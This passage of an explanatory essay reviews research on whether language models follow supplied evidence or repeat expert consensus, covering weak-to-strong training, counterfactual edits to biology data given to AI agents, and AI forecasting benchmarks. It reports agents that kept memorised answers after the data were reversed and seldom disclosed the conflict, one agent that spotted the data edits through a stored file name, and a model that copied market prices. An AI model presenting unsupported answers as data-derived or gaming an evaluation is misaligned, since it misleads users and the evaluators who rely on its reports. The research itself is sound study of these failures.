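If the supervisor scores 60% and the student's ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that much on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task that learning from human ratings depends on.

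The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer. Early experiments suggested that students also did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors with further training.

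Rewarding a student model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted its supervisor's labels, raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student. The reward works when the student's own answers are already more accurate than the supervisor's labels. If the student had learned the same mistaken consensus from its training text, the reward would presumably reinforce it.

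Later theory mostly explains when students avoid copying their teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the existing explanations: the student can represent more than its teacher, is more tightly constrained from fitting every label, or stops training before it learns the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and finds that the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit what the student can achieve. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead describes a filter trained to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and notes that bad labels often do more damage when the new questions differ from those in training.

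Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a sharper result for a simple class of learners. A student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors are equally inaccurate, with an average squared error of 5, but their students end up with errors of 3 and 6. A student with several supervisors also cannot find their common error by comparing them. Write each supervisor's answer as

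answer = truth + shared error + individual error

Subtracting one answer from another cancels both the truth and the shared error, leaving only the individual errors. No number of unlabeled examples can separate the truth from the shared error. That requires some labels independently known to be correct, which for a scientific question would have to come from something like the ulcer trials.

Models can probably copy an expert consensus more easily than the mistakes of a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had no existing representation of a weak supervisor's quirks. A model trained on thousands of statements of the acid theory can predict very well what a gastroenterologist would say. The experiments may therefore understate how readily models would copy human experts,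 though they did not measure this.

### Tasks with checkable results

When a program checks the answer, what most people believe no longer affects the reward. Suppose B is correct in the 60/40 example and a program can verify it. The model tries both answers during training, but only B is rewarded, so the probability of B rises from 40% toward 100%. A model trained only to predict text would give A every time at low temperature.

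Training only weakly pushes a model toward a correct answer that it rarely gives. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected reward then grows at a rate of p(1 − p) as training raises the log odds of the correct answer. That rate is 0.24 when p is 40% but only 0.001 when p is 0.1%. In 16 attempts, the model would almost certainly give the correct answer at least once if p were 40%, but would have only a 1.6% chance of doing so if p were 0.1%. Reasoning can help because a model may be able to work out, step by step, an answer that it would hardly ever have guessed.

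Such training could teach habits that are useful elsewhere, such as checking each step and abandoning an attractive answer that fails, but Wen and colleagues call the transfer of skills from checkable fields to others an open problem. They gave two saved versions of one model the same further training in mathematics, and the versions then scored 36.3% and 29.8% on GPQA, so the transfer depended heavily on the state of the model beforehand. However, this training used imitation of worked solutions, not reinforcement learning. Specialists also wrote GPQA's answer key, so even a large gain on the test would not show that a model had become better at noticing when specialists are wrong.

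### What to expect on new and contested questions

The experiments above used chess, small mathematical models, fictional facts and standard language tasks. None of them used an ongoing scientific dispute, so what follows is inference.

A model has no consensus to repeat on a question that nobody has written about. It can still predict what specialists would probably say, by analogy with what they have said about similar questions, and the result may look just like an independent judgment. When experts are divided, training to predict text pushes a model toward the majority answer. Training on ratings from people who like balance would push it toward reporting that experts disagree, which is more honest but requires no more weighing of evidence. How current models actually behave on such questions would have to be tested.

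The risk is greatest when experts agree and are wrong. Their error is common in the training text, even in good sources, and is shared by the people who rate the model's answers and write answer keys. Training on tasks with checkable answers helps correct the error only if what the model learns from them carries over to other questions, or if developers can extend these tasks to questions that later events settle. Some developers do this by training models to make forecasts.

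If these pressures dominate, a model's confidence in a scientific claim should correlate more with how often people have written the claim than with how strong the studies behind it are. Its confidence should also change little when someone gives it a sound study with evidence against the claim.

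## Testing whether an answer follows the data supplied

Researchers can check that last prediction by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. They gave each agent biological data and a question about it. The agents were nearly always right on the multiple-choice questions, but they often gave the same answer after Zhang and Li removed or reversed the evidence for it.

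### Why one run cannot settle the matter

In one question, an agent must pick which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. The accompanying file records each gene's activity in individual cells, so an agent can work out the answer by comparing the four genes. But PECAM1 is a textbook marker of endothelial cells, so an agent that loads the file, compares the genes and answers PECAM1 may have relied on the comparison, or it may have already known the answer and would have given it whatever the comparison showed.

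Zhang and Li prove that nobody can tell which by examining that run. For any record of a run, including the code, its output and the answer, there are two possible agents that would produce exactly that record from the original data but would respond differently to some change in the data. The proof constructs them:

1. The first agent compares the four genes and answers with the one that stands out.
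2. The second agent makes the same comparison and then always answers PECAM1.
3. On the original data, both write the same code, see the same output and give the same answer.
4. If someone swaps the readings so that another gene, PAX7, stands out, the first agent answers PAX7 and the second still answers PECAM1.
5. A grader who sees only the original run receives the same material from both agents, so it must give them the same score.

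The direct translator and the human simulator in the diamond example could not be told apart for the same reason. The proposition rules out certainty, but a careful record can still make the first agent more likely than the second. Only an experiment can show how common the second kind of agent is.

### Earlier tests that removed or altered the input

Models could answer questions without the intended evidence well before AI scientists existed. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models on reading-comprehension questions after removing either the passage or the question. On 14 of the 20 tasks in one collection, models that saw only the passage were right more than half the time, and sometimes did as well as models that also saw the question. In another collection, with stories of 20 sentences, models did about as well with only the last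 sentence as with the whole story. Removing the passage or the question reduced accuracy more in two other collections.

Later researchers altered the task instead of removing part of it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of 11 kinds of task, for example by swapping the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess. A model that has learned a general method should do about as well under the new rule. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% of the time in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, because it could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

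GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 addition rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so it was not just reciting memorized sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They acknowledge that an altered task may be a little harder, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

A model that does worse on unfamiliar material was not necessarily reciting memorized answers on familiar material. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous subjects and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, but kept the structure of the text and the questions. All nine models did worse at reasoning about the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. Yet when the models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real subject. Familiarity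 apparently helped them reason in some way other than supplying the answer.

All these studies compare average scores. If a model scores 60% without the passage and 90% with it, the passage helps, but the averages don't show which correct answers came from it.

### Intact, withdrawn and reversed evidence

Zhang and Li instead altered the data behind each question. They took most of their questions from BAISBench, a test for AI scientists introduced in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Luo, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the conclusions of 41 published studies into 193 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by the study's data. Zhang and Li found only 22 that could be answered with a single statistic computed from those data. For four of these, the data did not support the answer key, which left 18 questions from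 13 studies.

They made three altered versions of the data for each question:

- **Intact:** they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the donors, which leaves the evidence as it was.
- **Withdrawn:** they deleted the gene in question, removed the group of cells needed for a comparison, or made the candidate answers equally well supported.
- **Reversed:** they swapped the readings of two genes, moved a gene's activity to another type of cell, or thinned out one type of cell, so that the data supported a different option.

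The second and third versions are counterfactual. To check that each edit worked as intended, Zhang and Li preregistered a statistic for deciding the question. For the tendon question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They recalculated it on every edited file, so they knew which answer, if any, each version supported.

Zhang and Li also had to keep the agents from detecting the edits in other ways. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. After that, they rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program. The agents worked without web access, and a check of all 2,944 runs found no attempt to reach the answers or anything else outside the working folder.

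The same agent then answered the same question with each version of the data. Zhang and Li measured three things:

- *Invariance* is how often the answer stays the same when the evidence is intact.
- *Responsiveness* is how often the agent reacts to the other two versions. It reacts to a withdrawal by changing its answer or by reporting that the data do not support one, and to a reversal by giving the answer that the edited data support.
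- *Evidence-grounded accuracy* is the share of runs in which the agent is right on the original data, reacts to the withdrawal and follows the reversal.

Most correct answers fall into one of four groups.

| | Follows the reversal | Keeps its answer after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts to the withdrawal** | Derived from the data | Reacts only to missing evidence |
| **Does not react to the withdrawal** | Reached by elimination | Recalled |

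Only the first group counts toward evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent that eliminates options can find the right answer after a withdrawal because the file still contains the evidence against the other three. The remaining correct answers come from agents that respond to the reversal by choosing a third option or giving no answer. The names describe patterns of behavior, not what happened inside the model. The results of Tighidet and colleagues are a reason to be especially careful with the name "recalled".

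### How the agents responded

Zhang and Li ran three of Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code and two of OpenAI's GPT models in Codex CLI, testing each model three times on each version. They also ran one of the Claude models once in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research. The table gives percentages for the 18 BAISBench questions.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Follows reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
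|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | not tested | 72 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude models in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and a short description of the study. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation explains little of the difference, since their answers stayed the same 98% of the time when the evidence was intact, as often as when Zhang and Li repeated a run.

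After the withdrawals, the Claude models still received 77% of full marks under the official scoring. In 35% of these runs, the agent reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but it usually chose the original answer anyway, partly because it had to pick an option and none was "the data are insufficient". When Zhang and Li added that option, the agents chose it in 57% of the withdrawal runs and never on the original data, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The 77% is therefore better evidence that the test gives credit for informed guessing than that the agents failed to notice the missing data.

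The reversals are more informative because the edited data support a definite answer. The Claude models gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

The tendon question shows how these numbers arise. All 16 runs, across the six agents, were right on the original data. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file, all 16 still answered PECAM1, and only the three Haiku runs reported that the data did not support an answer. Opus noted that the gene was "not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li swapped the readings of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, five runs switched to PAX7: the three Haiku runs and two of the three GPT-5.6-Terra runs. Accuracy on this question is therefore 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. Under the official scoring, the 11 runs that ignored the swap got full marks and the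 five that followed it got zero.

Grading the agent's work as well as its answer did not solve this problem. Zhang and Li gave two language models the original answer key and had them grade condensed records of the runs. After a reversal, a run that followed the data outscored one that didn't in just 12% of comparisons with one grader and 10% with the other. These figures rose to 83% and 73% when Zhang and Li also told the graders that matching the key was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low.

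The four other problems came from GeneBench-Pro, a set of genetics problems with synthetic data, where prior knowledge helps little. The agents were often wrong on these problems but followed the data. In one problem the correct value was 2.40, and swapping the two groups in the data changed it to −2.40. Opus answered 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. It scored zero both times, although its answer followed the change in the data exactly. Over the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed as they should in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on unchanged data agreed (47%).

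The test used only eighteen questions, less than a tenth of BAISBench, so the estimates for single models are rough. For Opus, the 95% interval for following reversals runs from 39% to 80%. Haiku's higher evidence-grounded accuracy could be chance, and it partly reflects a tendency to change its answer when evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li counted only explicit reports of missing evidence, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

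The selected questions may also have been unusually easy to answer from memory. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 53% of BAISBench questions correctly without any data. GPT-5 is an older model and received no description of the study, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, 53% is about twice the rate expected from guessing, which independently confirms that many of these questions do not require the data.

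### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it cannot analyze the data well enough to notice the reversal, or because its prior knowledge overrides what it finds. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the data and text of ten questions with a meaningless code. This kept the evidence the same but prevented the agents from recognizing genes such as PECAM1.

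Without data, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The two GPT models changed in the same way. So the agents could do the analysis, but something about the names had kept them from acting on it.

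Prior knowledge is the obvious explanation, though Zhang and Li point out that hiding the names also removes other cues to meaning. In one of their comparisons, agents followed 62% of the reversals when they had answered the question correctly without data and 57% when they had not. If prior knowledge were the whole explanation, they should have followed fewer reversals when they already knew the answer.

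The experiment also does not show whether the agents were wrong to use what they knew. An agent that can read the names can recognize a biologically absurd result and suspect an error in the file. If it sees only codes, it cannot spot such a result and has no reason not to follow the data.

### When prior knowledge should outweigh a dataset

A biologist who opened the altered tendon file would not conclude that PAX7 marks endothelial cells. Suppose that an agent's prior odds are 99 to 1 that PECAM1 is the marker, and that the dataset has a Bayes factor of 20 against it. Then

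new odds = 99/1 × 1/20 = 99/20

or about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. The agent should still answer PECAM1, with less confidence than before. A second, independent dataset with the same result would bring the odds to 99 to 400, or 20%, and only then should the answer change.

A Bayes factor of 20 gives a dataset enough weight. If errors in preparing the data would produce a contrary result 5% of the time even when the textbooks are right, that result can be at most 20 times as likely when the textbooks are wrong as when they are right, however many cells the file contains.

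Errors of this general kind are common. Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, checked 70 human gene-expression datasets by comparing each sample's recorded sex with the activity of genes expressed in only one sex. They found apparent mislabeling in 46% of the datasets and 2% of the samples. The true rate must be higher, because the method cannot detect a swap between two people of the same sex. But a few mixed-up samples would seldom reverse a well-supported result, and the study did not measure how often a whole gene is mislabeled, as in the altered tendon file. Its findings are a reason to be suspicious of a surprising dataset, but the 5% figure cannot be derived from them.

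The calculation applies to a question about the world, such as which gene marks endothelial cells. The 99-to-1 odds about human biology have almost no bearing on which of four genes is most active in the endothelial cells in this file. After the swap, that gene is PAX7, so an agent that keeps its original answer is wrong about the file, even though it is right about which gene marks endothelial cells in general.

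BAISBench's questions are not all of one kind. Luo and colleagues describe the task as analyzing the data to identify conclusions "consistent with established findings". One of their sample questions asks what the data show, while another explicitly asks for an answer based on both the data and external knowledge. Taken literally, the tendon question asks which marker researchers used, so the correct answer is PECAM1 in every version of the data, even if PECAM1 has been deleted from the file.

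Zhang and Li offer three replies to this objection. First, they write that their measure does not penalize prior knowledge, because it tests only whether the answer still responds to the evidence. This is true only when the prior knowledge is weak. An agent that did the calculation above perfectly would lower its confidence from 99% to 83%, still answer PECAM1, and get no credit for the change.

Their second reply is better. They accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but point out that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. On either reading of the question, an agent that finds such a conflict should report it. The agents did give some sign of it. When they kept the original answer, they said the data fully supported it in only 13% of runs, compared with 84% when they followed the reversal. But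 a user who reads "partial support" would not learn that the data favored another option.

Zhang and Li add that the agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than the rest (67% against 61% overall). Their results for individual questions weaken this argument. Of the seven questions about proportions, the Claude models always followed the reversal on four, usually on one and never on two. Zhang and Li acknowledge that two of the seven, including one on which the models never followed the reversal, allow a second defensible analysis. Without those two, the models followed 80% of the ordinary-looking reversals, compared with 58% on the 11 questions about gene activity. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the agents were partly reacting to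 implausible data.

The third reply is that the agents distrusted data only when it contradicted the expected answer. Some selectivity is correct, because a surprising result is more likely to be an error than an expected one. In one run, Zhang and Li had altered the data to move the activity of the gene RHO from the rods of the retina to the cones. Sonnet found that RHO was most active in cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods from known biology. Zhang and Li list this among the failures, but Sonnet was right that something was wrong with the file, and it reported both the conflict and the basis for its answer. Opus did worse on another question. It found that a gene was barely active in the relevant cells but chose it anyway by ruling out the others, without concluding that the data were faulty.

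The experiment firmly establishes that a high score on such a test does not show that an agent used the data. It gives weaker support to the claim that the agents weighed the evidence badly, because keeping the original answer was reasonable on some questions. A fairer test would state which kind of question is being asked and record how far the agent's probability moved. Zhang and Li collected confidence ratings, which averaged 90 on the original data and 77 after a reversal. But the second average combines agents that switched answers with agents that did not, so it cannot show how much weight either group gave the data.

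### Models that follow the wrong source

Models do not reliably answer from the source they are told to use. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave models passages that agreed or disagreed with their prior knowledge. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 relied too much on its prior knowledge, scoring about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted that knowledge than if it agreed. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, it relied too much on the passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one.

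Models can also be far too easy to persuade. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a single false sentence before a factual question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answers in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. An unsourced sentence is much weaker evidence than a file of measurements, yet these models followed it more often than the agents followed the reversed data. The models and questions differed, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction suggests that models do not weigh evidence in proportion to its strength.

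Training models to ignore what they know would be a mistake. In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), the best Claude model tested solved 30% of the 23 problems that panels of up to five experts had failed to solve. Anthropic examined another Claude model's work and found that the model had solved some of these problems by combining stored knowledge with analysis of the data, though prior knowledge misled it on one easier problem.

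The BioMysteryBench questions also avoid much of the ambiguity in BAISBench. Their answers are facts that someone controlled or checked separately, such as which gene an experimenter switched off in the samples, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the data. But only the final answer is scored, so a model could still answer correctly from prior knowledge.

Counterfactual versions of such questions would show whether the answers follow the data. They would not be enough to test whether an agent weighs evidence, because an agent that believed every file it opened could get perfect evidence-grounded accuracy by analyzing the files competently. The test would also need files with realistic faults, where the agent should notice the fault and reject what the data suggest.

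## Measuring what a forecast adds to the crowd's

Altering the data behind a question shows whether a model's answer follows the data, but not whether its judgment improves on the experts'. To measure that, a researcher needs the experts' view, recorded in advance as a probability, and the eventual outcome. Forecasting is one of the few fields that provide both. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively give the event a chance of about 70%. Other websites collect probabilities from their users and combine them into a single forecast.

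Suppose that a crowd gives each of four events a 70% chance, and that the first three happen and the fourth does not. The crowd's Brier score is

(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.7²) / 4 = 0.19

Four models forecast the same events after seeing the crowd's figure.

| Model | Forecasts | Brier score | Gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Bolder copier | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 |
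| Contrarian | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Model that tells the events apart | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The copier adds nothing to the crowd's forecast, which was already public, even though its score of 0.19 is better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The last model gains 0.12, and more than two-thirds of that comes from giving a lower probability than the crowd did to the one event that did not happen.

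### How ForecastBench works

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the Institute releases 500 questions about future events, so no model can have memorized the answers. Using public data series, a program generates half of the questions, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record a month later. The Institute takes the other half, called market questions, from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One of these was whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

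The two main leaderboards are the baseline and the tournament. Models on the baseline board answer without tools or access to any market forecast. Entrants on the tournament board may search the web, combine several models or use any other method. Their prompts include the market's forecast, usually from ten days before the deadline.

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model on the tournament board's market questions, although several newer models had entered. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Copying a good market is sensible for someone who only wants accurate probabilities. But it is little evidence of what the model could do without the market, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge.

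### Level with the superforecasters

ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently beaten the combined forecasts of ordinary crowds. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The p-value for the gap between Cassi's overall score and the superforecasters' was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

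A test that finds no difference may have too little data to detect one. The Institute lists this among its caveats because many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares people and current systems on different questions. It adjusts statistically for the questions' difficulty, but this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

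In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results by early December.

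More recent evidence from another tournament supports the Institute's claim. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot.

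The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. This does not show how much either group adds to the market's forecast, because the superforecasters on ForecastBench, like the AI systems, saw the market prices. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### The copier line

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score that an entrant on ForecastBench would get by submitting the market price unchanged. Dominus is the pseudonym of someone who posted the analysis on a forum in August 2026, with public code that anyone can run on the Institute's published data. The calculation follows from the Institute's own scoring rule for market questions:

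1. On each question, take the forecaster's squared error and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline. The average of these differences is the forecaster's adjusted score, which is negative for anyone who beats that price.
2. A forecaster who submits the deadline price has an adjusted score of exactly zero.
3. To convert adjusted scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50, the Institute adds C, the market's own average Brier score:

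   index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

4. On August 11, 2026, C was 0.076935. Copying the deadline price would therefore have earned 100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.26.
5. The price in the prompts was about ten days older, and its Brier score was worse by 0.007594 on average. Copying that price would have earned

   100 × (1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) = 70.93

The last figure is the *copier line*. The formula converts the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 to 75.6, which matches the Institute's leaderboard, so Dominus appears to have the rule right. The superforecasters are 4.7 points above the line, and Cassi is 5.7 points above it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were on or below the line.

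An entrant with web access could score above 70.93 without any judgment by looking up the current price just before the deadline, as Bastani and colleagues pointed out in 2025. For systems that can search, 72.26 is therefore the fairer baseline, and 239 of the 273 entries scored at or below it.

Both lines move as new questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 in April 2026 and the nearest AI system at 75.8. By August the superforecasters had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The pool of questions had become harder for the market, which raised C and lowered everyone's index. The line for the deadline price also fell, from 76.31 to 72.26. A score of 75.8 was slightly below that line in April but would have been well above it in August.

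### How many forecasters beat the price

Dominus tested the 527 forecasters who had answered at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. According to the post, 442 of them did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

The correction matters because some forecasters will beat the price by luck. About 90 of the 527 were not clearly worse than the price. Even if none of those 90 had a real advantage, the usual 95% test would identify about two of them as better. It identified two, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

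Dominus argues that these two should be tested without correction because other people had named them before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it already had a high score, presumably on many of the same questions.

Dominus's description of the result is also flawed. The test used adjusted scores, which subtract the error of the deadline price, but that price was not in anyone's prompt. The 442 therefore did worse than a price about ten days newer than the one they saw. Some of them may have matched the older price, and the two leaders probably beat it by more than the test suggests. Most entrants still fall short of the older price, since three-quarters of the leaderboard is at or below 70.93, but the claim that nobody beats the price they saw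 is not well supported.

A second result, which does not depend on the choice of price, comes from the Institute's own baseline models. The Institute runs them twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, and the improvement appeared in 29 of 30 runs. But the market price itself scored 70.93, so on average the models made their forecasts worse by departing from the price they were given.

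These baseline models had no search tools. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested whether missing news explains such results, using 15 models and 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Douven compared each model with the market price on the date the model's training data ended, so the traders had no later news either. The models were still substantially less accurate. Either they lacked judgment as well as information, in Elga's terms, or the traders had information from before that date that the models had not absorbed.

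### Weighing the crowd's forecast and the model's together

A model below the copier line can still improve the crowd's forecast. In the example with four events, suppose a model forecasts 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.1975, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.19. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45, which scores 0.171, better than either. The model's probabilities are too low overall, but it correctly rates the fourth event as less likely than the others.

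Economists test for this with a method called *forecast encompassing*. They take a set of past questions and find the weights on the two forecasts that would have predicted the outcomes best. In its simplest form, the combined forecast is

w × model's forecast + (1 − w) × crowd's forecast

and w is the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest Brier score. If w is 0, the crowd's forecast encompasses the model's, meaning that someone who already has the crowd's forecast gains nothing from the model. A perfect copier leaves w undetermined, because every weight gives the same forecast.

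*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several AI agents search the news independently and each make a forecast. A supervising agent then runs further searches to resolve disagreements among them. Finally, a formula moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The table shows the results on two sets of questions, with 95% intervals for the weights.

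| | ForecastBench market questions | Actively traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 76 | 1,610 |
| Brier score of the AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score of the market price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the AIA Forecaster | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Brier score of the combination | 0.079 | 0.106 |

In the second column of results, the system was less accurate than the market, but it received a third of the weight when the two were combined, and the combination was more accurate than the market alone. A leaderboard that ranked the system against the market would not have shown that the system improved the combined forecast.

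The weight of 0.87 in the first column probably overstates the system's independent contribution, because the forecasts in the regression seem to have already included the market price, which would leave the price little to add. In a separate experiment on the ForecastBench market questions, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and the table also shows 0.075. The 0.085 is better evidence of independent judgment. Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites in that run, and the system still did better than the price, which scored 0.096. The margin is uncertain because there were only 76 questions.

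Alur and colleagues ran these tests on events that had already happened, so a search could have turned up the outcome. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and removing every suspicious result changed the score on ForecastBench by only 0.17%. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such studies, does not accept tests on past events as conclusive and calls for live tournaments. Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test, in which the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but its 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate.

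### When disagreement with the crowd is useful

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out exactly when a less accurate model helps. For each question, let

- d = the model's forecast minus the crowd's
- e = the crowd's forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0)

With the best possible weight on the model, the Brier score improves by

(average of d × e)² / (average of d²)

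A model adds to the crowd's forecast when its disagreements with the crowd tend to point toward the truth. If it is above the crowd as often when the crowd is too high as when the crowd is too low, the products d × e cancel and the gain is zero, however large the disagreements are. The formula also allows a negative weight, so a model whose disagreements reliably point away from the truth is useful too, provided the pattern is known.

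Tiwari and colleagues tried this on 4,974 questions with four open models without search access. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, which came from markets, crowds or statistical models. Combining the models' forecasts with the outside ones still improved on the outside forecasts alone by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models contributed most on questions where few people had traded or forecast.

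When the researchers included the outside forecast in the prompt, the gain available from combining it with the model's forecast fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Seeing the market price improves a model's score on ForecastBench, but here seeing the outside forecast removed about half of what the model could contribute. The model's forecast became less independent, just as a tenth expert who copies the first adds little. Someone who wants a model's opinion in addition to the experts' should therefore ask for it before telling the model what the experts think.

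Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, reached a bleaker result using 25 rounds of ForecastBench in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It measured how much adding a forecast to the market price raises the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Forecasts from the standard models that the Institute runs typically multiplied that probability by about 1.001, compared with about 1.095 for those from individual superforecasters. Models released in 2026 did no better than those from 2024.

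The comparison with people comes from a single round, in which 23 superforecasters together answered 56 market questions. The difference on those questions was statistically significant, but the interval ran from almost zero to twice the estimate. The result also applies to standard models, not to research systems such as Cassi's or the AIA Forecaster. Outside teams' systems did slightly better than the standard models, though that advantage nearly disappeared without their best round.

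The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tiwari and colleagues included small crowds and statistical forecasts, which leave more room for improvement, while Vaticinus covered only market questions. Both results fit the view that a model without fresh information can add a little to a small crowd's forecast and almost nothing to an actively traded market.

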